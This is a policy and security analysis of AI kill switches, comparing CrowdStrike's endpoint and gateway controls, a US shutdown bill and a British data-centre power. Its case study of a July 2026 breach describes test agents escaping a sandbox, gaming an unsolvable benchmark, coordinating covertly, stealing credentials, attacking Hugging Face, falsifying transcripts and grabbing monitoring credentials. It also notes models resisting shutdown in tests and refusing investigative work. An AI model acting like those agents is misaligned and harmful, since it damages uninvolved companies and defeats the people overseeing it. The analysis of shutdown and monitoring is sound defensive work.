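Controls on building AI would also give officials more opportunities for abuse. An official who can block training based on a forecast needs less evidence than one who must prove that an incident has occurred. Anyone alarmed by the June order should be more alarmed by these controls. Amodei recognised the danger in his June essay, where he asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

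Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage. Anthropic could afford evaluators and delays more easily than a small competitor. Congress could reduce this advantage by applying the rules only above a high spending threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does, but the few companies above it would still strongly influence how regulators defined a safe model.

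One developer, or even one country, can't achieve much by slowing down on its own. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A national law would do more because it would bind all the country's leading developers, but companies abroad could continue. A lasting ban on superintelligence would need an agreement among every country able to build it, with inspections they all trusted. Congress doesn't need such an agreement to require American developers to install a switch.

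## What an endpoint tool can and cannot reach

A kill switch can stop only the agents it reaches, no matter who controls it. For example, a security tool on an insurer's laptops can reach an agent running on them even if the agent uses an open-weight model. A shutdown order to the model's developer would not affect that agent. But the tool can't stop an agent that a software supplier runs on its own servers. It can protect the insurer's machines from an attacker's agent, but that agent will keep running elsewhere.

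When CrowdStrike's switch launched in November 2026, it worked at the gateway, so it had a shorter reach than this. It would reliably stop the agent in only one of the eight situations below.

### Eight situations and five switches

The table uses the insurer from the earlier examples to show whether each switch would stop an agent from taking further steps. In each case, someone with the authority to act has noticed the problem and uses the switch correctly, and the agent has no second model to fall back on.

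The insurer holds the first three switches. The fourth is an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act, which would go to the model's developer. The fifth is closing a data centre where the agent or its model runs, which the British amendment would allow. Unless the table mentions an open-weight model, the agent uses a hosted model from a developer that the American bill covers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

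| Situation | End the agent's process | Block the model at the gateway | Revoke credentials | US order to the developer | Shut the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a managed laptop, traffic through the gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they include the model key | Yes | Only if no other site takes over |
| Same agent, traffic outside the gateway | Yes | No | Yes, if the insurer controls the model key | Yes | Only if no other site takes over |
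| Agent on an unmanaged device | Only by the device's owner | Rarely | Ends its access to the insurer's systems | Yes | Only if no other site takes over |
| Agent that an outside software vendor hosts | Only by the vendor | Rarely | Ends its access to systems outside the vendor's | Yes, along with the vendor's other customers if the order covers the whole model | Only if no other site takes over |
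| Agent in the insurer's cloud | Yes, if the insurer's tools cover it | Yes, if its traffic goes that way | Yes, if they include the model key | Yes | Only if no other site takes over |
| Open-weight model on a managed laptop | Yes | Rarely | Ends its access to other systems | No | No |
| Attacker's agent working from outside | No | No | Closes the accounts it has taken over | Only if it uses a covered developer's model | Only if officials know where it runs |
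| Frontier model inside its developer | Only by the developer | Only by the developer | Only by the developer | Possibly | Yes, for copies at that site |

Most of these answers are deduced from the companies' descriptions of their tools and the wording of the proposals. The evidence is strongest for the developer's switch, because Anthropic took two models offline for everyone in June 2026, within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. The department used export law, but the technical step would be much the same under the AI Kill Switch Act.

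IT departments routinely end programs and cancel keys, so these steps will probably also work on a simple agent. They are less certain to work on an agent that has started several subagents or holds several keys. The British shutdown power has never been law, so no minister has tried to use it.

There is less evidence about CrowdStrike's product. The company claims that the product detects 99% of prompt attacks and responds in under 100 milliseconds, according to NAND Research. The 99% figure measures how well the software spots malicious instructions, and is little evidence of how reliably it can stop an agent. NAND Research wrote in September that the product's wider success would depend partly on whether its claims held up under testing by independent security teams.

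Without waiting for those tests, the insurer could start a harmless agent in each place where it uses AI, try to stop it, and record what happened.

### Why the route to the model matters

The first two rows describe the same agent on the same laptop. The gateway block stops it in one case and has no effect in the other, because a gateway can block only the requests that pass through it.

Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reports that the switch cuts an agent off from its models without deleting its code. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, compared the switch to a circuit breaker and also spoke of killing a process "at the root". The circuit breaker comparison better describes what customers could use at launch, since a breaker cuts the power but leaves the appliance plugged in.

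In a June announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) said that companies' AI traffic runs across multiple gateways and models, which makes it harder to see as a whole. CrowdStrike named eight partners whose products it could connect to, including Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and JetStream.

Suppose the insurer's programmers use one gateway, its claims department uses another, and a small firm it bought last year has a third. If the security team has connected only the first two to Guardian, a block will miss every agent that uses the third. Connecting the third gateway is simple in principle, but somebody has to know it exists.

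JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, said in the same announcement that gateways alone provide only "surface-level visibility". JetStream sells controls that act elsewhere, so Rajamani has an interest in saying this, but the criticism is fair. A gateway handles the text that passes between the agent and the model. It can't detect whether a command already running on the laptop has deleted a folder.

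CrowdStrike may be able to close part of this gap. Its November announcement (CrowdStrike, 2026) lists "endpoint network inspection" among the ways Guardian stops unauthorised agent activity, which suggests that the sensor can examine traffic on the laptop before it leaves. If the sensor can also block an agent's requests there, the insurer could cut off the model on any managed device, with or without a gateway.

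Until then, ending the process is the surest way to stop an agent whose traffic bypasses the gateway. Cancelling the model key also works if the key belongs to the insurer. If a programmer has connected the agent to a personal account with the developer, only the programmer or the developer can cancel that key, but the insurer can still withdraw the agent's access to the insurer's systems.

CrowdStrike's identity service could make that last step less urgent. SiliconANGLE reports that the service grants access only for the length of a task, so even an unwatched agent would lose its access when the task ended. This applies only to agents that get their access through the service. An agent using a programmer's ordinary login would keep that access until somebody withdrew it.

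### What the sensor can see on a managed device

Even on a managed device, where an endpoint tool works best, it does not monitor every agent equally well. In its September blog post on Guardian, CrowdStrike limited several functions to "supported" agents. For these agents, the security team can connect a prompt to the tool calls and system actions that followed. The list of permitted agents is also based on supported types.

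An agent outside the supported list would still be partly visible. In a March press release, CrowdStrike (2026) said that its sensor records the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application on the endpoint. If a programmer installed an unsupported coding agent, the security team could see that a program had deleted 400 files, and could isolate the laptop. The team might not see what the programmer had asked the agent to do, which would make it harder to tell whether the deletion was a mistake.

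An endpoint tool's reach also depends on the operating system. CrowdStrike's press release on Guardian's launch mentioned Windows and macOS, while the company's blog post of the same day also listed Linux among the systems where Guardian finds agents. Many servers run Linux, so a customer should ask which functions work there, since a tool that can find an agent on a Linux server may not be able to stop it.

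### A local open-weight model is easy for the insurer to stop

Neither government's proposed powers can reach a model that runs on an office laptop. No developer can stop it, and there is no data centre to close. But it may be one of the easiest cases for the insurer, which controls the machine that both the agent and the model are on.

An agent on a laptop usually runs through two programs, the harness and a runtime that loads the model and produces its outputs. Ending the harness stops the agent. Ending only the runtime keeps the agent from choosing another step, but it also cuts off anything else on the laptop that uses the model.

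In a March blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) said that its discovery software could already find AI applications, agents and model runtimes on endpoints. The security team can use it to find local models, which the gateway would usually miss because a laptop can run a model stored on its own disk without sending requests over the network.

Revoking the agent's credentials would protect the customer database but not the files on the laptop, because the agent can use the model without a key from an outside company. If the agent is damaging those files, somebody has to end its process.

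The same model is much harder to stop on a personal computer, because the insurer has no sensor there and neither government could stop the model through its developer. The owner can stop it, and the insurer can deny it access to company systems, but none of the five switches would let anyone else stop the agent itself.

### Agents that run on other companies' servers

Many companies use agents they have never installed. Suppose the insurer's sales staff keep customer records in a vendor's software, and the vendor adds an agent that answers customers' emails. The harness runs on the vendor's servers and sends its requests to the model from there, so they never pass through the insurer's gateway. The insurer's sensor can detect a browser window at most.

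The insurer can withdraw any access it has given the agent to its other systems, such as email or the claims database. That doesn't cut the agent off from the customer records, which the vendor already stores. To stop the agent completely, the insurer needs an off switch in the vendor's settings, or help from the vendor's staff.

CrowdStrike has tools that help with the first part of this job. In its March blog post, the company described a service that lists the agents on outside software platforms, with their owners, permissions and data sources. The post said the service connects to Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI Enterprise GPT and Nexos.ai. A security team can use the list to find an agent with too much access and identify its owner.

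CrowdStrike acknowledged that these connections would not reveal every AI service that employees use without approval, so it also checks records of the internet addresses each device has looked up. If an employee's laptop looks up the address of an unfamiliar AI service, the security team learns that somebody may be using it. The team cannot use the record to see what the agent at the other end is doing or to stop it. The records also come only from devices with CrowdStrike's sensor, so they miss employees who use the same service from a home computer.

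An agent in the insurer's own cloud is easier to stop because the insurer controls the software on the servers it rents. The insurer can end the agent, remove its credentials or shut down the server. CrowdStrike said in March that its customers would be able to isolate or terminate AI workloads in the cloud from one console. The function was then in an early test version, with general release planned for the following quarter.

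Stopping a cloud agent for good can take an extra step. Companies often run cloud software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs. The systems that manage containers commonly replace one that stops, because for most software an unexpected stop is a fault. The security team would therefore have to end the current copy and also change the instruction that keeps the agent running.

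This is also why closing one data centre might do little. The insurer may have set up its software to restart at another site after a power cut, and a minister's order to close the first site could trigger the same restart.

The insurer has fewer options on an unmanaged device, such as a contractor's laptop, than in its own cloud. It can't end the agent's process there, and the device's requests to a model will usually go straight to the internet. Revoking the contractor's access would keep the agent out of company systems from then on, but the agent would still have any files it had already downloaded. A company that lets contractors use their own machines should therefore care more about how quickly it can revoke access than about any switch on the endpoint.

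### How much AI companies have, and how many could stop it

The difference between managed and unmanaged agents matters more if companies have a lot of AI they know little about. CrowdStrike said in March that its sensors had detected more than 1,800 different AI applications on customers' devices, and nearly 160 million instances of them.

These figures show that AI software is common, but they are not a count of agents, since they presumably include applications that only answer questions. They also leave out every device without CrowdStrike's sensor and probably most agents that run on outside vendors' servers. They do not show how many of the 1,800 applications the customers already knew about.

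The variety of AI applications may be a bigger problem than their number. In March, CrowdStrike announced that it would extend its protection against prompt attacks to desktop AI applications, and it named eight, including ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor. Those eight probably account for a large share of use, and the company may have added more since. But a security team with a clear view of only the popular applications could still miss an unusual one that a single department relies on.

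The best independent evidence about stopping AI comes from a poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields. ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 56% said they did not know. Another 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

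The European results were similar. ISACA (2026) reports that 59% of European respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour.

Respondents who answered "don't know" may still work for an organisation that has a switch. ISACA surveyed individuals with many different jobs, and an auditor, for example, may not know what the security team can do. The poll also covered AI systems in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot. Even so, their work involves controlling technology, and many of them would need to know the answer in an emergency.

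The poll in ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* gives another reason for caution, because only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Even if all of them were among the 32% who expected to stop a system within an hour, the other 20% would be relying on a process that was undocumented or, as far as they knew, not regularly tested, so well over half of the answers of "within an hour" would be estimates.

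A new product would help some of these organisations, but many could make progress without one by listing their agents, deciding who may stop each one, and practising shutdowns. A company that skipped this work could install CrowdStrike's switch and still not know which model to block. ISACA recommends similar steps and adds that organisations need fallback options for when an AI system goes offline.

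### An attacker's own agent

CrowdStrike's switch is for a company's internal agents. An attacker's agent runs on machines the attacker owns, has rented, or has broken into, so the victim has no process to end and no gateway to block.

This gap may matter more as attackers adopt agents. Kurtz told the Barcelona conference that agents were putting advanced attack capabilities within reach of far more people (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). He sells protection against such attacks, so his claim is not independent evidence of a trend.

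An order to a developer would not help if the attacker is running an open-weight model. If the attacker uses a hosted model, perhaps through resold access, the developer can suspend the account. The U.S. Congress draft would also require developers to be able to suspend a pattern of use, which could help when several accounts behave the same way. The developer would first need to connect the attack to the accounts, and the victim may not know which model the attacker used.

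A data centre order could stop an open-weight model running on rented servers, but officials would first have to find the servers, which an attacker might be renting in another country.

For the victim, ordinary security tools are more useful than any kill switch. An attacker's agent still has to act on the victim's systems, for example by logging in with a stolen password or running a program on a server. The sensor may be able to block the program, and the IT department can cancel the password. Either step can stop the attack without stopping the agent itself.

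BizTech (2026) quotes Kurtz as saying that AI "hasn't changed the attack, it has changed its speed", which supports this approach. If he is right, a hospital worried about AI attackers should probably spend money on installing updates and protecting passwords before it buys a switch for its own agents.

The answer changes if the attacker takes over an agent that already belongs to the victim. CrowdStrike calls this "living off the AI land", and warns that agents on programmers' machines often have broad permissions and little supervision. An attacker who misled the insurer's coding agent would be using a program on the insurer's laptop, under an account the insurer controls, so ending the process or revoking the account would work as it does for an agent that goes wrong by itself.

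So "AI attack" covers two different problems for a security team. An alert about a strange command could come from the company's own agent under an attacker's influence, or from a program an outsider has placed on the laptop. Guardian's record of what happened could help the team tell which. Blocking the company's model at the gateway would help only if the company's agent is the source; otherwise it would disable useful agents while the attack continued.

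### A frontier model inside its developer

When a developer uses a new model for its own research, no customer has any control over the model. Like the insurer with its coding agent, the developer can install sensors on its machines, send the model's traffic through a checkpoint and limit the model's credentials. It can also stop inference directly, which the insurer can't do.

CrowdStrike's argument for giving the switch to whoever runs the agents also applies to developers. But outsiders have to trust the developer to use its switch. If the model behaved badly, the developer's managers might want to keep an important project running, and people outside the company might not know there was a decision to make.

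An American order could help only if the misbehaviour happened outside structured testing and the bill applied to the internal model, which the draft leaves unclear.

Closing the data centre would stop the copies there, whatever the bill said about the developer, but not copies at other sites. A British minister could order the closure only after a serious compromise of a protected network or system.

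Some models have interfered with shutdown attempts in tests, so any switch should work without the model's cooperation.

### What remains after the agent stops

A kill switch can stop an agent without undoing the damage it has already done. Suppose the insurer's claims agent starts making mistakes at 2 p.m. and an administrator stops it at 2:40. By then it has emailed a file of medical details to the wrong broker, started 40 payments, changed the bank details on 12 policies and scheduled a nightly report.

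The email has left the insurer's control, and no switch can retrieve it, though stopping the agent earlier could have kept it from being sent. Staff can ask the broker to delete the file, and a careful broker probably will, but nobody can be sure that no copy remains. The insurer may also have to tell the policyholders and a regulator.

How easily the insurer can stop or recover a payment depends on how far it has gone. Staff may be able to cancel payments still waiting in the insurer's own system. Once a bank has completed a payment, the insurer usually needs help from the bank or the recipient to get the money back. If 25 of the 40 payments were still waiting at 2:40, the insurer could cancel those in a few minutes but could spend weeks trying to recover the other 15.

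The insurer can correct the bank details itself because it controls the database. Staff need a list of the 12 policies so that they can correct only those, because restoring the whole database from that morning's backup would also erase every proper change employees had made since then. Until staff correct the details, the next ordinary payment on one of these policies could go to the wrong account, even with no AI involved.

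The nightly report may be the easiest to miss. An agent can set it up as an ordinary scheduled program that does not use a model. Neither ending the agent's process nor blocking it at the gateway would stop that program. If the program sends customer data to the wrong address, it will do so again that night unless somebody finds it.

The same problem arises when an agent passes work to someone else. If the insurer's claims agent has asked a repair company's agent to order parts, the second agent may carry on after the first one stops. Only the repair company can stop its agent, so somebody at the insurer has to tell the repair company that the request was a mistake.

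All these repairs depend on a good record of what the agent did. In the ISACA poll, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or no confidence. For organisations in the second group, the hours after a successful shutdown could be the hardest part, because they would have to find the damage before they could repair it.

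A security team should therefore save the agent's record before clearing it. The developer's records might not include everything that happened on the insurer's systems, so the insurer has to keep its own logs of file changes and outgoing messages.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause confusion. If the agent had moved 600 of 1,000 claims from an old system to a new one, some staff might look for a claim in the wrong system. This is rarely a reason to let a dangerous agent continue, but the team will probably have to spend time sorting out the unfinished work.

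A safer approach would be to require a person's approval before an agent does something hard to reverse. The insurer could let its claims agent read files and draft letters freely, but ask an employee to approve each payment and any email that contains medical details. This would slow the agent down, and employees might start approving requests without reading them. But someone would have a chance to catch a mistake before money or data left the company.

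In the ISACA poll, only 36% of respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, and 26% said that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. Another 11% said people step in only when something alerts them to a possible problem, and 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. Many low-risk actions don't need approval, so 36% is not necessarily too low. The figure would be more worrying if the remaining organisations let their agents make payments and send confidential data without approval.

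## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: would either switch have stopped it?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. CrowdStrike and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act both cite the breach to support their proposals.

Probably neither switch would have stopped the agents. CrowdStrike's gateway block did not exist yet, and it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents and their models ran at OpenAI. The bill might not have allowed a shutdown order, and any order would have come too late. OpenAI could have stopped the agents itself. It had warnings weeks earlier, but its staff did not understand how serious the warnings were.

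### How a test became a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and could download software only through an internal service called Artifactory. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also released to customers that month, and others ran on a research model for internal use only, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

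Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and used the service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

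OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material that would help them pass the test.

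On 10 July the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. The next day they began extracting secrets from the company's servers. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents then gained administrator access to a group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face found that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. But in the clean-up, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell leftover test code from real malware, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

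Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked its own agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the day after.

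### OpenAI had a switch and turned the tests back on

OpenAI controlled the test, the models and the machines, so it had the means to stop the agents, and it had at least three chances to do so before the attack on Hugging Face.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

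On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed Artifactory, responders found that the agents had obtained administrator access to it. This time OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter controls. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC the agents were back on the internet, and later that day they rebuilt the message board by a different method.

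OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) rightly emphasizes the incident response, because a better switch would not have helped people who saw no reason to keep the system off.

The restart was risky partly because OpenAI had repaired the service but not the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and ending a run does not change what a model has learned. Before restarting, OpenAI should have required evidence about the model's behaviour as well as the repairs.

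Stopping only some of the agents would not have been enough either. Early on 12 July many of the agents' runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. The remaining agents could use what others had left on the board. That evening they joined Hugging Face's private network, and shortly after midnight they copied its source code. CrowdStrike's promised control for stopping one agent on one machine would have been too narrow. OpenAI has since begun building a tool that can halt every test of a chosen type, which is a better fit.

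Any such tool also has to withstand the agents it is meant to stop. OpenAI intended Artifactory as a controlled route to outside software, much as a company uses an AI gateway to control traffic to models, but the agents used it to get out. On 19 July they also obtained credentials belonging to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with credentials like these might be able to interfere with the program meant to stop it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* recommends that the riskiest agents have an emergency shutdown that is independent of the system it controls.

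### What Hugging Face could block

Like any victim of an outside agent, Hugging Face could act only on what the agents did inside its own systems.

The first theft would have been hard to block because there was no unfamiliar program for a sensor to end. At 04:38 on 11 July, Hugging Face's own software opened a malicious data file and returned secrets from the server. The agents first ran their own commands there at 16:07, and later installed a small program that collected new instructions every five seconds. A sensor could have ended that program or blocked it from starting.

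Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. This is plausible, but Elastic made the claim after Hugging Face published the details. Hugging Face's own tools also detected signs of the attack. *The Hugging Face Incident* (Waizel, 2026) reports that the company's AI-based system connected several ambiguous signals but did not rate them as serious enough to alert the on-call staff quickly.

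Even with a faster alert, ending one program would have achieved little, since the agents had set up self-restarting programs on 11 servers. Cutting network access worked because it separated the agents from all 11 servers. Hugging Face also replaced the stolen credentials so that the agents could not log in again.

These steps protected Hugging Face but left the agents running. Over the following six days, agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

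### Kurtz and Shipley on what would have helped

CrowdStrike's Kurtz gives the defenders less credit. "The company was spared because of the agent’s intent, not the defense," he told the September conference, Alspach reports. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation, so Kurtz may know details that neither company has published, but he was also using the case to sell a new defence product.

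Kurtz is largely right about why the agents did not destroy anything. They had enough access to do serious damage, but Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it ran every destructive command to the company's cloud service as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

But the agents' limited aim did not restrain them. Most kept attacking even though they already had the answer the test required, because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. One agent reasoned that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part, but a company could not safely rely on so many agents all showing restraint.

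Kurtz is also too dismissive of the defence. Hugging Face's staff cut the agents off while they were still active, and nobody knows what the agents would have done with another week.

He concludes that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face did run into this problem when Anthropic's models refused much of the work of analysing the attack, and it had to switch to an open-weight model. But that mainly affected the investigation. To stop the attack earlier, the company needed an alert that reached someone. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

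According to SiliconANGLE, Shipley, CrowdStrike's product chief, said the company's identity service could give each agent a unique identity, which would prevent the agents from working together or reaching systems they weren't authorized to use.

OpenAI had already tried something close to the first part of this. Its agents originally shared one Artifactory credential, which the company removed from new research work on 5 and 6 July. The agents then rebuilt the message board with requests that did not need a login. Wijk and colleagues explain that being able to install software was enough, because Artifactory was not designed to keep its users apart.

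Unique identities would therefore have blocked the board only if Artifactory had required one for every request and hidden each agent's activity from the others. The identities would still have helped responders trace which agents were writing messages.

Shipley's point about access rights is stronger, but it applies mainly to Hugging Face. The agents entered with real users' credentials and later forged their own, so an identity issued by OpenAI would have made no difference there. They gained control of several groups of servers through one shared account that had administrator rights by mistake. If that account had been limited to the rights it needed, the agents would have had to find another route.

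### Would the bill have counted this as an incident?

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the breach when they introduced the bill, but they can't have had it in mind when they drafted it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft predates either company's disclosure. The U.S. Congress draft is stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July. If that is Washington time, it was about three hours after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face.

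The draft excludes events during structured testing. ExploitGym was a structured test that was still running, and the agents were trying to pass it. Read strictly, the exclusion would put the sponsors' main example outside their bill.

There is a good argument against that reading, and a court might well accept it. By 11 July the agents had left the test environment and were attacking a company that had never agreed to take part. The exclusion exists so that developers can provoke dangerous behaviour where it can do no harm, and that reason no longer applies once the behaviour reaches somebody else's servers. Congress could settle the question by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

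Some of the earlier misbehaviour would be easier to cover because it happened in training, which is not obviously a form of testing. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving each other messages and trying to get round OpenAI's restrictions.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have needed to show that the breach was one of the bill's four kinds of incident. Nobody died, and the damage was probably well below $100 million. The agents tried to hide their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, which may not count as a monitoring mechanism. The Secretary could have argued more easily that the agents had changed their safety restrictions without permission.

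A second obstacle is that the draft is unclear about models a developer keeps for itself. OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company, and GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but only OpenAI could use the research model that did most of the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the emergency power as applying to a "deployed model". If so, the Secretary could have stopped the copies of Sol in the test but not the research model.

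If the draft covers internal models, the research model would probably have met the cost threshold, because OpenAI says it was comparable in scale to Sol. Stopping it would not have cut off any customers, so it would be odd to leave such models out.

Even if the bill covered the research model, an order could not have prevented the breach. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and would have had until 4 August to report it. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July but did not know which model was behind the attack, so the Secretary would not have known which developer should receive the order.

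A shutdown order might have sped up the clean-up. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, but it then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. Government inspectors checking OpenAI's compliance might have found that version sooner.

Of the bill's provisions, the reporting rule could have done the most good. If the unauthorised internet access in late May had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, a month before the attack. But the rule would have depended on the same staff recognising what they had seen, and some of the leaders handling the problem in July still did not recognise it.

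### People had hours to act

Kurtz told the September conference that attacks now happen so fast that there is "actually no time at all" to deal with them. The Hugging Face attack was fast in the sense that no person could have reviewed its actions as they happened. Investigators recovered records of 7,677 actions from 11 July alone, or about one every 11 seconds.

But most of the agents' actions failed, and their progress was much slower. The table gives the main intervals, using times from the two companies' accounts.

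| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 04:38 on 11 July | First command run on its servers, 16:07 | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| First command, 16:07 | Full control of a server, 19:53 | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| First command, 16:07 | Control of several groups of servers, 22:43 | 6 hours 36 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
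| OpenAI's alert, 12:03 on 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, 20 July | Reporting deadline under the US bill, 4 August | 15 days |

With a clear alert after the first theft, a responder at Hugging Face would have had most of a day to cut the agents off before they controlled several groups of servers. A faster attack would leave less time. In an experiment by Waizel's company, Cato Networks, an agent took administrator control of a network in 40 minutes, though Cato had built that network for the test.

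The weekend timing may also have mattered. Going by the dates in OpenAI's report, its alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, the last just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Most of the attack on Hugging Face also took place over a weekend. Agents work at the same pace at weekends, so a company that runs them every day needs someone available to stop them on any day.

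OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. If this rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had reached staff immediately, they would have paused the tests at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

The rule might have mattered even more on 27 June, when staff investigated a real problem and decided to let the test continue. If OpenAI had rated the alert as serious enough, the new rule would have forbidden this, because it allows a test to continue only if the alert is false.

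The evidence on OpenAI's reaction times comes from the company itself. The study by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, so they did not assess how staff handled the earlier warnings or the alert on 19 July.

### When software should pull the switch

OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an alert within a short time. Its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

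Internal tests are a good place to start because a false alarm wastes some of the developer's time and computing power, but no customer loses service. Choosing the trigger is difficult, though. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so software that stopped a run at any sign of an attack would stop nearly every run.

A fixed boundary would work better. OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the open internet, but they reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July. A shutdown at that moment would have come more than three days before the first theft from Hugging Face. Some of Artifactory's internet traffic was legitimate, so the software would have needed to check what Artifactory was fetching for the agents.

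OpenAI relies more on monitors that read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, so they may do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour. The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, which is a reason to give monitors a separate record that agents can't edit.

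Automatic shutdown is riskier for a company like Hugging Face, whose servers are running work for customers. It may also fail to trigger. SANS notes that the agents' early probes each looked too minor to justify an alarm. Software using the same thresholds would not have shut anything down in response.

Waizel recommends that companies approve narrow containment measures in advance, and SANS reports a recommendation that each agent have a named owner authorized to shut it down. For example, Hugging Face could let software immediately isolate a single data-processing server and alert a person, who would decide whether to cut off the rest.

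## What a mistaken or late shutdown costs, and who should decide

A company that lets software stop agents without waiting for a person accepts that the software will sometimes stop harmless ones, because a person might decide too late. A government with a shutdown power faces the same choice, but its mistakes would affect far more people.

Mistaken and late shutdowns have both happened outside AI. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled millions of computers that should have kept running. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. These cases suggest that a company should stop its own agents on fairly weak evidence, because it can usually restart them with little disruption. A government should need much stronger evidence to keep a popular model offline for weeks.

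### CrowdStrike's own outage in July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its Falcon sensor, the program Guardian now uses to watch agents. The update disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off air, flights were delayed or cancelled, and hospitals cancelled appointments. Estimates of worldwide losses exceed $10 billion, or about $1,200 per device.

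Between full releases of the sensor's code, CrowdStrike sends small files that tell the sensor which new patterns of behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one of these files. In February 2024 the company had added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this detection method listed 21 pieces of information for the sensor to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

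Nobody noticed for five months that the 21st item was missing, because the early files accepted any value for it and the sensor never had to read it. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value. A new file on 19 July required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read the missing item, reached memory beyond the end of its list and crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking files before release had passed this one because it was also designed for 21 items.

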